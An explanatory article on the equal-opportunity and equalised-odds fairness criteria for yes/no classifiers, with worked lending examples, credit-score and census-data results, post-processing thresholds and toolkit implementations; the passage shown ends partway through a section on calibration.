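# Equal opportunity and equalised odds: requiring equal error rates only for the positive outcome

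## What the two rules require and why the weaker one was proposed

Equal opportunity is a statistical test of fairness for systems that make yes/no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. It considers only people who truly belong to the positive class, such as those who would repay, and requires the system to accept the same share of them in each group, such as each race, sex or age band. Equalised odds is stricter because it also requires the system to accept the same share of those who would not repay in each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed both tests in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, and they are still standard ten years later. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) evaluates its models on these two and one older rule, demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates across groups.

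### A yes/no classifier and its errors

A classifier uses the available facts about a person to make a prediction, Ŷ, of a true outcome, Y, that the decision maker does not yet know. Both are either 1 or 0. For a lender, Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay, Y = 0 means that the applicant would default, and Ŷ = 1 means that the lender grants the loan. The letter A stands for the applicant's group. Repayment is the positive outcome here, and a positive decision is good for the applicant. In other settings a positive result can be bad for the person, as when a medical test finds a disease.

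Each decision has one of four results. A repayer who gets the loan is a true positive, and a repayer whom the lender refuses is a false negative. A defaulter who gets the loan is a false positive, and a defaulter whom the lender refuses is a true negative. Counting these within one group gives the quantities on which everything later depends:

- The base rate is the share of the group whose true outcome is positive.
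- The true positive rate is the share of repayers whom the lender accepts.
- The false negative rate is the share of repayers whom the lender refuses.
- The false positive rate is the share of defaulters whom the lender accepts.
- Precision is the share of accepted applicants who repay.

A false negative rate is calculated only among positives, so a phrase like "equal false negative rates among qualified applicants" is redundant. The true positive rate and the false negative rate add up to one, so equalising one across groups also equalises the other. Precision is the share of accepted applicants who repay, whereas an error rate is the share of people with the same outcome, such as those who would repay, whom the lender misclassifies.

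Most classifiers compute a score and accept everyone above a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets in more repayers and more defaulters, so both the true positive rate and the false positive rate go up. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. A score is calibrated if, in each group, the predicted probabilities match how often people turn out positive. For example, among people with a predicted probability of 0.7, seven in ten turn out positive in each group.

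### The rules as formulas

Equalised odds holds when, for any two groups a and b,

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for both y = 1 and y = 0.

Equalised odds requires the groups to have equal true positive rates (the case y = 1) and equal false positive rates (the case y = 0). This means that among people with the same true outcome, knowing a person's group does not help predict the decision.

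Equal opportunity keeps the line for y = 1 and drops the other:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b).

The discarded half, equal false positive rates, has a name too, predictive equality. Demographic parity ignores the true outcome altogether:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).

A small example separates the three. Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 would repay.

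| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers accepted, out of 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Defaulters accepted, out of 500 | 50 | 150 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 30% |
| Acceptance rate | 45% | 55% |
| Precision | 89% | 73% |

Equal opportunity holds exactly, because a repayer in either group has an 80% chance of getting the loan. Equalised odds fails, because a defaulter in group b is three times as likely to get a loan as a defaulter in group a. Demographic parity also fails. Among people who received loans, 11% of those in group a and 27% of those in group b defaulted.

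One identity ties these numbers together. Everyone whom the lender accepts is either a true positive or a false positive, so

acceptance rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

The acceptance rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 for group a and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55 for group b. Since the base rates and true positive rates match, the whole gap comes from the difference in false positive rates.

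When base rates differ, that signal can disappear. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank that uses a classifier to shortlist mortgage applications. Of the applicants, 2,000 of the 6,000 experienced workers and 200 of the 2,000 young workers would repay on time. At one setting, the classifier shortlists 70% of the repayers and 30% of all applicants in each group, so it satisfies both equal opportunity and demographic parity. But its false positive rate is 10% for experienced workers and 25.6% for young workers, and about 78% of the experienced workers on the shortlist would repay, compared with 23% of the young workers. An audit that tested only for equal opportunity and demographic parity would miss both differences.

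The same identity shows why equalised odds cannot be so accommodating. If both groups share one true positive rate and one false positive rate, then, as Bargh and colleagues derive, their acceptance rates can match only when

(difference in base rates) × (true positive rate − false positive rate) = 0.

Either the base rates are equal, or the classifier accepts defaulters at the same rate as repayers and is no better than random selection. Equal opportunity avoids this constraint because it allows the two groups' false positive rates to differ.

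Teaching examples can hide the difference between the two rules. In Google's *Fairness* course material, a college admits 40% of qualified candidates from each group (14 of 35 in the majority and 6 of 15 in the minority). Equal opportunity therefore holds, even though overall admission rates differ (17.5% for the majority and 30% for the minority). Equalised odds also holds, because the college admits no unqualified candidates, so the false positive rate is zero for both groups.

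### Why Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed a weaker rule

Hardt and colleagues argued mainly against demographic parity, for two reasons. First, it does not ensure fairness, because a lender could pick qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in another and still match the percentages. This can happen without malice if the lender has too little training data on one group. Second, it can require a lender to give up accuracy. A perfect classifier has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero, so by the identity above its acceptance rate in each group equals that group's base rate. If one group repays more often than another, a lender following demographic parity therefore cannot lend to everyone who would repay and no one else. Equalised odds and equal opportunity always permit the perfect classifier.

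The first complaint still applies in part to equal opportunity. In the textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) imagine a company that hires carefully from one group and carelessly, at the same rate, from another. The carelessly chosen hires do worse on average, and their group acquires a bad track record. The chapter adds that similar arguments apply to other statistical criteria, and the loan table above is an example. Equal opportunity requires the lender to identify group b's repayers as reliably as group a's, but it doesn't stop the lender from also approving three times as many of group b's defaulters. The resulting 27% default rate is the kind of record that the next lender will hold against the group.

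Hardt and colleagues justified dropping the requirement of equal false positive rates by observing that people often think of Y = 1 as the "advantaged" outcome, such as not defaulting on a loan, being admitted to a college or receiving a promotion. One may then choose to require non-discrimination only among people who reach that outcome. In lending, this means that people who pay back their loans should have had an equal chance of getting one, while the rule sets no requirement for those who default. Their paper spends only a few sentences on this argument. *Classification* makes the moral idea more explicit by describing a false negative, where acceptance is desirable, as a denied opportunity. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, a guide to an open-source Python library for fairness testing, says the rule may suit cases where extra false positives are much less likely to cause harm than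 missed true positives. A lender has to check whether this holds for its loans, because an unaffordable loan can hurt the borrower as well as the bank.

Equal opportunity was also proposed because it typically allows a more useful classifier. Every classifier that satisfies equalised odds also satisfies equal opportunity, so the best classifier under the weaker rule is never worse than the best under the stricter one. On the paper's American credit-score data, the lender kept 92.8% of its maximum profit under equal opportunity and 80.2% under equalised odds.

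The weaker rule is also simpler to apply. Hardt and colleagues wanted a method that leaves the trained model alone and changes only the decisions drawn from its scores, which is now known as post-processing. The two groups' ROC curves can be drawn on one chart, with the false positive rate along the bottom and the true positive rate up the side. Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point on this chart. If the curves differ, they may meet only in the corners, where the lender accepts nobody or everybody. Reaching a shared point anywhere else generally requires randomisation, with some applicants accepted or rejected by chance according to set probabilities. Equal opportunity requires only that both groups be at the same height. If the curves are continuous, a horizontal line across the chart meets each one at a point that corresponds to an ordinary threshold. The lender then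 needs only two fixed cut-offs, one per group, and chooses the height that gives the lowest combined cost.

The paper also defends both rules by appealing to incentives. If a lender's score is poor at separating group b's repayers from its defaulters, the lender cannot turn the whole group away. It must either accept group b's repayers at the same rate as everyone else's and absorb the extra defaults, or pay for better data. This shifts what the paper calls the "burden of uncertainty" from the protected class to the decision maker. The argument seems right, but it assumes that the lender bears the cost of a false positive.

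### What the paper assumed about data

Hardt and colleagues did not argue for equal opportunity on the ground that it needs less of the data and so copes better with dirty records, though a common account of the paper says they did. For both rules, they assumed that the joint distribution of group, outcome and prediction was known. When all three are binary, eight numbers describe this distribution. The authors thought that, with groups and outcomes reasonably balanced, ordinary samples would estimate these numbers accurately enough for sampling error to be ignored. In their conclusions, they told users to choose reliable target variables and warned that the measurement of the target might itself be unreliable or biased.

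The argument from imperfect data came later, and the definition alone does not support it. A true positive rate is only as reliable as the records of who was truly positive, and the Alan Turing Institute's *Equal Opportunity Difference* page lists the need for accurate positive labels among the measure's limitations. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a better score on the metric does not amount to justice if the labels come from discriminatory judgments under an earlier system.

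Hardt and colleagues offered the rules as a way to discover and measure concerns about fairness, which people who know the field must then investigate. Even with perfect data, they wrote, passing or failing the test does not prove that a predictor is fair or unfair.

Their reason was that both rules are what they called oblivious, meaning that the rules use only the joint statistics of group, outcome and prediction and ignore how the prediction was made. To show what such rules can miss, the researchers constructed two imaginary worlds. In the first, the best available score combines a person's financial activity with their group, or with a stand-in for it such as the language they speak at home, so group membership itself raises or lowers the score. In the second, the score is simply a person's wealth, which differs between the groups and alone determines the chance of repayment. Most people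 would judge the two scores differently, but the researchers chose the distributions so that group, outcome and score have identical joint statistics in both worlds. With their numbers, the most accurate cut-off in either world accepts about 98% of the people who would repay in one group and 50% in the other. Equal opportunity therefore fails by the same margin in each, and no other test built from these quantities could tell the two worlds apart.

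### Which outcome counts as positive

Equal opportunity protects only one class of people, so someone must decide which class that is. Google describes the condition for using it as a "clear-cut preferred label" and suggests equalised odds when getting both classes right is equally important.

The choice of positive outcome determines which error equal opportunity equalises. In the example of two groups of 1,000, the lender could make the same loans but code default as 1, as a risk team might, so that a positive decision means flagging someone as a bad risk. The lender then flags 450 of the 500 defaulters in group a and 350 of the 500 in group b. The true positive rates are 90% and 70%, so equal opportunity fails by 20 points. The 20% of repayers whom the lender refuses in each group are now false positives instead of false negatives. Equalised odds and demographic parity give the same answer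 under either coding.

*Classification* calls this inversion a frequent source of confusion, but the chapter's own credit-scoring example describes the false positive rate as the rate of negative predictions among people with positive performance, which is the false negative rate. The 2016 paper gives "default on loan" as an example of a target in its introduction, then treats not defaulting as the advantaged outcome when it defines the rule. The intended meaning is easy to work out for credit, but for reoffending scores, where the positive outcome is usually a new offence, the coding is part of what people disagree about.

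### How software libraries apply the rule

Software toolkits test equal opportunity by comparing true positive rates. Fairlearn reports the largest group rate minus the smallest, so zero means the rule is met. AIF360, another Python toolkit, reports the difference in recall (another name for the true positive rate) between the unprivileged and the privileged group. It lets the user set the positive label, which is 1 by default. A user who accepts that default without checking how the data codes the outcome may be testing the wrong error. TorchMetrics computes a ratio instead, so the ideal value is 1, according to Lightning AI's *Group Fairness* documentation. For the original loan example, Fairlearn's equal opportunity difference would be 0. Its equalised odds difference, which is the larger of the true positive gap and the false positive gap, would be 0.20.

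Fairlearn can also enforce the rule during training. Its constraint for true positive rate parity gives cases with Y = 0 a weight of zero, so predictions for those cases do not affect whether the fairness requirement is met.

Fairlearn has a post-processing tool, based on the 2016 algorithm, for models that already exist. It lists true positive rate parity and false negative rate parity as separate options, although the two are equivalent. Since version 0.13.0, users can also let the groups' rates differ within a chosen tolerance, except under equalised odds. The tool needs each person's group when a decision is made. According to Fairlearn's documentation, using separate thresholds for separate groups might count as disparate treatment under American law or direct discrimination under European law.

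In practice, using one plain threshold for each group may equalise true positive rates only approximately. Real data give a finite number of distinct scores, so the ROC curve rises in steps, and the horizontal line marking the target true positive rate can pass between them. An example in Fairlearn uses hospital records of diabetes patients, where the positive outcome is readmission, which is bad for the patient. To match true positive rates exactly, the tool predicts readmission for every woman with a score above 0.110 and, at random, for about 37% of those between 0.096 and 0.110. For men, the random band is narrower and the chance of a predicted readmission within it is 0.2%, so the rule is almost a single cut-off at 0.104.

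On the same records, now with race as the protected attribute, equalised odds requires far more randomisation. The model predicts readmission best for Asian patients, and no threshold can make it as inaccurate for them as for the other groups. The tool therefore ignores an Asian patient's score with probability 0.445 and instead predicts readmission at random, with probability 0.511. According to Fairlearn's guide, philosophers call this levelling down, where the better-served group loses accuracy and the worse-served group gains nothing in absolute terms. The tool never needs this extra random step under equal opportunity.

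## Credit scores: setting the thresholds and counting the cost

Hardt and colleagues tested their rules on 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk credit scores from 2003. The scores run from 300 to 850, and a higher score means a lower risk of default. The positive outcome is avoiding default. A person defaulted if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account over the next 18 to 24 months. The protected attribute is race, with four groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic.

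The researchers imagined a lender that breaks even on people with an 82% chance of not defaulting. That chance corresponds to a score of 620, a common cut-off for prime-rate loans. At break-even, the expected gain from repayment equals the expected loss from default, so one default costs this lender as much as it earns from about 4.6 repaid loans (82/18).

People are far more likely to default on at least one of their accounts than on a particular new loan, for which a score of 620 implies a risk of only about 2%. The researchers chose the broader definition because a higher default rate makes the difference between the two rules easier to see. Their profit figures therefore illustrate the rules rather than forecast a bank's losses. The records also cannot show how people would have handled loans they never received.

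### What each policy cost the lender

The study compared five policies. In each, the lender maximises profit while keeping one thing equal across the four groups.

| Policy | What must be equal across groups | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing | 100% |
| Race-blind | The score threshold | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | True positive rate and false positive rate | 80.2% |
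| Demographic parity | Acceptance rate | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity cost the lender 7.2% of its maximum profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity cost. Equalised odds cost 19.8%. These figures assume that the lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay, and they change with the break-even point.

The race-blind policy gave up almost no profit, but among people who would not have defaulted, it made Black people much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people. Demographic parity reversed this disadvantage. The equal opportunity thresholds fell between those of the two policies.

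Equalised odds was expensive because the scores predict default more accurately for white borrowers than for other groups, and the rule stops the lender from using that extra accuracy. The lender also became more cautious, so people in every group who would have repaid found it slightly harder to get a loan.

### How the lender finds the thresholds

Each possible threshold puts a group at one point on the ROC chart, and profit can go on the same chart. If b is a group's base rate, then

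profit per applicant = b × true positive rate × gain from a repaid loan − (1 − b) × false positive rate × loss from a default.

Points with equal profit lie on a straight line that slopes upwards, and lines further up and to the left mean more profit. The group's most profitable threshold is at the point where the group's curve touches the highest-profit line it reaches.

Under equal opportunity, the lender must choose the height of the horizontal line that fixes every group's threshold. A group's cost at any height is the profit the lender loses by not using that group's best threshold. On the chart, this cost is proportional to the horizontal gap between the group's curve and its best profit line. Hardt and colleagues point out that the cost is a convex function of the true positive rate, so it has a single minimum, which the lender can find with a ternary search. The lender compares the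 total cost at one third and two thirds of the range, discards the outer third next to the costlier point, and repeats the process on the remaining range. After 20 rounds, that range is about 0.03 percentage points wide.

At the most profitable common true positive rate, the lender typically makes some unprofitable loans in one group and turns down some profitable ones in another. Lowering the rate would give up more profit in the second group than it saved in the first, and raising it would lose more in the first group than it gained in the second. Larger groups have more effect on total profit, so the chosen rate is close to the one that would be most profitable for the largest group alone.

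Equalised odds requires all the groups to be at the same point on the chart. A lender can move a group below its curve by randomising. If it tosses a coin for each applicant to choose between a strict and a lenient threshold, the group lands halfway along the straight line between the points for those thresholds. The lender cannot move a group above its curve without better information. The only points open to every group are therefore those under all the curves, and the upper edge of that region follows whichever curve is lowest at each false positive rate. On that edge, the lender can use an ordinary threshold for the worst-predicted group but has to randomise its decisions about the other groups.

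Equal opportunity can also require randomness if the scores are coarse. The hospital example above needed a little because its scores came in steps. In the extreme case, the model gives only yes or no. Suppose such a model accepts 80% of repayers in group a and 60% in group b, along with 10% of defaulters in each. The lender has no scores, so it can't close the gap by setting thresholds. It could reject a random quarter of the people the model accepts in group a, which lowers their true positive rate to 60% and their false positive rate to 7.5%. Or it could accept a random half of the people the model rejects in group b, which raises that group's true positive rate to 80% but its false positive rate to 55%. The best correction may mix the two, and Hardt and colleagues show that a small linear program can find it.

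### When one group is harder to predict

A simplified example shows what happens to false positives when a score works better for one group. Suppose scores are normally distributed with variance 1. Defaulters' scores centre on 0 in both groups. Repayers' scores centre on 2 in group A but on 1 in group B, so group B's repayers are harder to tell from its defaulters.

To accept 80% of repayers in each group, the lender must set each group's threshold 0.84 below the average score of its repayers, which gives 1.16 for group A and 0.16 for group B. About 12% of group A's defaulters score above their threshold, compared with about 44% of group B's.

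| Policy | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 1 for everyone | 84% | 50% | 16% | 16% |
| Equal opportunity at 80% | 80% | 80% | 12% | 44% |
| Equalised odds at 80% | 80% | 80% | 44% | 44% |

With a single threshold, the lender refuses half of group B's repayers but 16% of group A's, because the scores are less accurate for group B. Equal opportunity removes that gap but creates a gap in error rates among defaulters. Equalised odds removes both gaps by making the lender's decisions about group A as inaccurate as its decisions about group B.

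If half of each group would repay, 13% of group A's borrowers default under equal opportunity, compared with 35% of group B's. The lender also treats applicants with the same chance of repaying differently. If that chance is between 42% and 58%, it accepts those in group B and refuses those in group A. Replacing the raw scores with calibrated probabilities would not change this, because the thresholds would become 58% for group A and 42% for group B.

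### Who pays for poor prediction

Hardt and colleagues accept that equal opportunity makes it easier for defaulters to get loans if they belong to a minority. They defend this with the incentive argument described earlier, that the lender now bears the cost of predicting badly. Otherwise, a profit-maximising lender may not find it worthwhile to work out who in a small group would repay.

We can test this argument with the normal-score example. Suppose that the lender breaks even on applicants with an 82% chance of repaying, half of each group would repay, and group B makes up a tenth of applicants. To maximise profit, the lender would accept 60% of repayers in group A and only 15% in group B. Under equal opportunity, it would do best to accept 54% in both, which earns 89% of the maximum profit. Now suppose that better data make group B as predictable as group A. An unconstrained lender's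 profit would rise by 9.5% of the original maximum, and that of a lender under equal opportunity by 20.5%. The rule therefore more than doubles the lender's incentive to improve its data on group B.

Group A's repayers lose out as well as the lender, because their acceptance rate falls from 60% to 54%. If the two groups were the same size, the most profitable common rate would be 32%, and almost half of the group A repayers who would otherwise have got loans would be refused. Equal opportunity sets no minimum acceptance rate for repayers, so a lender can meet it partly by lending less to the better-predicted group.

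The incentive is also weaker for small groups, because the cost of predicting a group badly is roughly proportional to its size. Hardt and colleagues note that under equalised odds, by contrast, one badly predicted group, however small, limits the lender's accuracy for everyone.

The remaining people affected are group B's defaulters. In the example where group B is a tenth of applicants, the share of these defaulters who get loans rises from 2% to 19%. Whether this helps them depends on how defaulting affects them.

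### When more loans leave borrowers worse off

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models how one round of lending affects credit scores. A borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after default, while a rejected applicant's score stays the same on average. In the paper's terms, a policy causes "active harm" to a group if it lowers the group's average score, and "relative harm" if it leaves the group with a lower average than profit maximisation would.

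As a lender accepts more of a group, starting with the highest scorers, the group's average score first rises and then falls. The first borrowers will probably repay, but later ones are more likely to default, and eventually the drops in their scores outweigh the earlier gains. Liu and colleagues call this relationship the outcome curve.

The curve for group B in the normal-score example needs figures for how much repayment raises a credit score and how much default lowers it. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, used a gain of 75 points for repayment and a loss of 150 for default in one of their simulations. With those figures, a loan raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds.

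| Lending to group B | Repayers accepted | Defaulters accepted | Change in average credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 15% | 2% | +4.2 |
| Best for the group's average score | 42% | 12% | +7.1 |
| Equal opportunity, B a tenth of applicants | 54% | 19% | +6.4 |
| Equal opportunity at 80% | 80% | 44% | −2.8 |

Equal opportunity with a 54% target helps group B more than profit maximisation does, although it goes past the point that would help the group most. With an 80% target, it makes group B worse off than if nobody had lent to it, while group A's average score rises by about 21 points. A lender that breaks even at 82% would not choose the 80% target here, but a regulator might impose it, and a lender that sells its loans on might not mind the defaults.

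Liu and colleagues show that a lender can cause this kind of harm even when it chooses the common rate itself. They assume that the lender is more cautious than the borrower needs to be, since a default costs it the sum lent and a repaid loan earns it only interest. Under that assumption, maximising profit never causes active harm, but equal opportunity can. This can happen when the true positive rate that suits the larger group would push the disadvantaged group's average score below its original level. If the disadvantaged group is a small enough share of applicants, the lender's profits from the larger group determine the common rate, and it over-lends to the disadvantaged group.

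Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the group it is meant to help. Suppose a profit-maximising lender accepts 20% of a disadvantaged group and 40% of another, but these loans reach 70% of the disadvantaged group's repayers and 60% of the other group's. This can happen when a few people in the disadvantaged group have excellent scores and many have poor ones. Because the disadvantaged group has the higher true positive rate, equal opportunity pushes its acceptance rate down further, whereas demographic parity would push it up.

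Liu and colleagues found settings in which demographic parity harms a group and equal opportunity helps it, and others in which the reverse happens. Equal opportunity is the safer, more conservative rule when the groups' score distributions have the same shape and differ only in their average, provided that lending to everyone above the disadvantaged group's average would raise that average. In their simulation on the 2003 credit scores, demographic parity caused active harm and equal opportunity did not.

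Errors in credit scores can strengthen the case for a fairness rule. If a lender underestimates how well a disadvantaged group would repay, it lends that group too little, so the rule can increase lending further before it does harm.

Outcomes may also look better over many rounds of lending than over one. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) reports a simulation of repeated lending, using credit-score data by race, in which equal opportunity improved both groups and led them to good long-run positions. The result depends on the starting conditions and on the simplifying assumption that the score distribution has the same shape in every group. It shows that harm isn't inevitable, as the one-round model also implies.

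Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated the lender's later losses. They drew 500,000 applicants from the score distributions of Black and white Americans, let the first round of decisions change their scores, and then applied the same thresholds again. In these simulations, a rejection lowered a person's score by 50 points. When the lender gave some weight to the rejection rate of the worse-off group, its later losses could be lower than if it had ignored fairness. With a 75-point gain for repayment, the lender achieved this by lowering the threshold for Black applicants from about 655 to about 580 and leaving the threshold for white applicants unchanged. Some of the new borrowers repaid and were better risks when they applied again.

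The benefit to the lender disappeared when the aim was to equalise the two rejection rates. The lender could then also meet the aim by refusing more white applicants, and the threshold for white applicants rose from about 600 to 700. The lender's later losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight. These runs compared rejection rates rather than true positive rates, but a lender can also meet equal opportunity by refusing more applicants from one group, as the fall in group A's acceptance rate showed.

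Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a measure close to equal opportunity can mislead. It counts rejected applicants who would have repaid. If rejection damages a person's ability to repay more than a default would, a stricter threshold can reduce that count in the next round because some of the people rejected can no longer repay, so the measure improves while the group becomes worse off. An audit that tracks the true positive rate over time would also need to check whether the number of people who would repay is shrinking.

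Liu and colleagues suggest that the lender choose the threshold that most improves the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the table above, that means accepting 42% of group B's repayers if the lost profit stays within that limit. This avoids over-lending, but it requires a reliable model of how loans affect people, whereas equal opportunity needs only a record of who repaid.

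### Capping false positives as well

Another response is to keep equal opportunity but also limit false positives, which it does not constrain. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity*, combined the rule with the Neyman–Pearson approach to classification, which caps the rate of the more serious kind of error and minimises the other. A lender using this method caps the share of defaulters who get loans, keeps the difference between the groups' true positive rates within a chosen tolerance, and accepts as many repayers as it can within those limits.

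The researchers prove that, for continuous scores, some pair of thresholds always satisfies both limits. One of their examples has two groups of equal size, each with as many repayers as defaulters. Defaulters' scores centre on 0 and repayers' on 4, but scores in group b are three times as spread out as those in group a. The false positive rate can be at most 10%, and the groups' true positive rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points. The best thresholds are 3.20 for group a and 2.53 for group b, which together accept 74% of repayers.

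However, the ceiling applies to the two groups combined, so their false positive rates can differ widely. At these thresholds, the lender accepts fewer than 0.1% of group a's defaulters and about 20% of group b's. The average is 10%, so the lender has controlled its total risk, but borrowers in group b have little protection from loans they cannot repay.

A separate ceiling on each group's false positive rate would protect them, but fewer repayers would get loans. In the earlier normal-score example, holding group B's false positive rate to 12% limits its true positive rate to about 44%. Equal opportunity then requires the same true positive rate for group A, although the lender could have accepted 80% of group A's repayers within the same ceiling.

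Fan and colleagues also tested their method on the records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, of whom 6,636 had defaulted. They used gender as the protected attribute, capped false positives at 10%, and allowed a gap of up to 5 percentage points in true positive rates. They repeated the test 1,000 times with different splits of the data.

| Method | Defaulters accepted | Repayers refused | Average gap in true positive rates | Runs with a gap above 5 points |
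|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 63.3% | 5.8% | 1.7 points | 0% |
| Ceiling on false positives only | 8.8% | 70.1% | 5.0 points | 45.6% |
| Ceiling and equal opportunity | 8.8% | 70.1% | 2.5 points | 4.7% |

The ordinary model already treated men and women almost equally, but it accepted most defaulters. Imposing the 10% ceiling created a gender gap in nearly half of the runs, and the equal opportunity limit removed most of that gap without visibly increasing the number of repayers refused. The ceiling itself led the lender to turn away seven in ten people who would have repaid. A lender would have to decide whether the ceiling is worth that much lost business, and fairness between men and women has little bearing on that decision.

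### A case where post-processing fails

All the threshold methods so far are forms of post-processing, so they can use only the trained model's output. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) constructed a case in which that output contains nothing useful. They designed the case for equalised odds, but post-processing also fails there for equal opportunity.

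In one example, half of all applicants would repay. Group membership matches the outcome for 95% of people, so nearly everyone in group 1 repays and nearly everyone in group 0 defaults. A second clue, such as a savings record, matches the outcome for 90% of people in either group. A model built to make yes/no decisions with the fewest errors will approve everyone in group 1 and reject everyone in group 0, without using the savings record.

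A post-processing step uses only the model's answer and the applicant's group, which now carry the same information. It must therefore accept every member of a group with the same probability, which is both the group's true positive rate and its false positive rate. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so the lender must use the same probability for both groups. Half of its decisions will be wrong whatever probability it picks, which is no better than chance. Dropping the condition on false positives doesn't help the lender, because the two rates are always equal within each group.

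Yet accepting everyone with a good savings record would have given a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, satisfying both rules with an error rate of only 10%.

The failure comes from reducing the prediction to yes or no too early. In group 1, the chance of repayment is about 99% with a good savings record and 68% with a bad one, and the model turns both into a yes. In group 0, the chances are 32% and 0.6%, and the model turns both into a no. If the model had kept the probabilities, the lender could have accepted exactly the people with good savings records by setting a threshold of 80% for group 1 and 20% for group 0.

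Keeping probabilities isn't always enough. In a second example, Woodworth and colleagues limited the model to very few features. The model again used group membership and discarded the other clue, and post-processing could not recover it. They concluded that training should generally take fairness into account, with a correction afterwards. But they also proved that finding the best fair yes/no classifier can be computationally intractable.

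Hardt and colleagues had already explained when post-processing works. If the model's score is the true probability of a positive outcome given everything known about the person, the right thresholds produce the best possible classifier under either rule. If the score is close to that ideal, the result is close to the best. They measure closeness by comparing the shares of people that the real and ideal scores put above each threshold, separately for repayers and defaulters in each group. If the largest difference is d, and the loss from an error is at most 1, the extra expected loss is no more than 2√2 × d.

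### How post-processing performs on real data

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested this by training and evaluating 11,000 models in 11 scenarios on six datasets. Five came from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey, and covered tasks such as predicting income, employment and health insurance coverage. The main tests compared four racial groups.

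The researchers trained 1,000 models for each of the five census tasks, using 20 methods with 50 different settings each. Four of the methods were ordinary, such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The other 16 combined an ordinary method with a technique that either adjusts the data before training or adds a fairness constraint during training.

Earlier comparisons had often put post-processing at a disadvantage. Researchers typically made it equalise error rates exactly, while rival methods left small gaps and kept more accuracy. The rival methods could also start from better underlying models. Cruz and Hardt therefore allowed post-processing the same gap as its rivals. To account for differences in the underlying models, they reset each finished model's group thresholds for accuracy alone. This step, which they call "unprocessing", shows how good the underlying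 scores are without the fairness constraint.

Cruz and Hardt then chose the model whose unprocessed version was most accurate, without looking at fairness, and post-processed it to every level of tolerance. On every dataset, this model matched or beat all the others at every level, within 95% confidence intervals. The counterexamples of Woodworth and colleagues did not appear in practice. Cruz and Hardt suggest that gradient boosting already comes close to the ideal score on data of this kind.

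In these tests, a fairness method produced the most accurate underlying model on three of the five census tasks. But the benefit came from better scores, and setting a separate threshold for each group could then achieve any trade-off that the method offered. One of the stronger training-time methods took about ten times as long to fit as ordinary gradient boosting.

The benchmark used equalised odds and tabular data, so it does not directly test equal opportunity or models that use images and text. The same result is likely for equal opportunity, because the theoretical guarantee for near-ideal scores covers both rules. The legal doubts about group thresholds are a bigger practical obstacle. A lender that is not allowed to use race in its decisions cannot set thresholds by racial group, the method that performed best in the benchmark, but it could still use some of the training-time methods.

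Where group thresholds are allowed, tolerating small differences in error rates can make equalised odds much less awkward to apply. In one example from Cruz and Hardt, exact equality required random decisions for some groups. Letting the error rates differ between groups by up to 5 percentage points removed the need for randomisation and brought each group closer to its own best threshold.

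## Income prediction: why false positive rates stay unequal

Setting a threshold for each group changes the decisions but not the predicted probabilities, and sometimes people use the probability itself. A recruiter might look at a candidate's predicted chance of earning more than $50,000 before deciding what salary to offer. A figure of 70% is only useful if it means the same for a woman as for a man, so the score has to be calibrated in each group. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) proved in *On Fairness and Calibration* that a calibrated score can have equal false negative rates or equal false positive rates across groups. Equalised odds requires both, which is impossible when base rates differ unless the predictions are perfect.

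### The experiment on census data

The researchers tested this on Adult, a standard dataset of about 48,800 people. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Module 4*, the records come from the 1994 US census and include twice as many men as women. The positive outcome is an income above $50,000. A high prediction is good for the person, because the imagined user is a recruiter who might otherwise underestimate what a woman earns. *Beyond Impossibility* (Gultchin, Giffard-Roisin and colleagues, 2022) gives base rates of 30% for men and 11% for women.

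Pleiss and colleagues trained a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine on 14 facts about each person, then averaged their predictions. They set aside a tenth of the data for tuning and the fairness correction, and another tenth for the final test.

A probability isn't just right or wrong, so the error rates need broader definitions. The average false positive rate is the mean probability of high income that the model gives to low earners. The average false negative rate is the mean amount by which high earners' probabilities fall short of 1, so a high earner with a prediction of 0.7 counts as 0.3 of a false negative. If a model outputs only 0 and 1, these averages equal the ordinary error rates.

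Before any correction, the scores were roughly calibrated for both sexes, but high-earning women received lower probabilities than high-earning men. The researchers then corrected the scores in two ways:

- The calibrated correction equalised the average false negative rates and kept both sets of scores roughly calibrated. It also widened the gap in false positive rates and raised the overall error.
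- The equalised-odds correction of Hardt and colleagues brought both error rates close to equality, but the women's scores were no longer calibrated. It works by reversing some predictions at random, so that a probability of 0.1 becomes 0.9.

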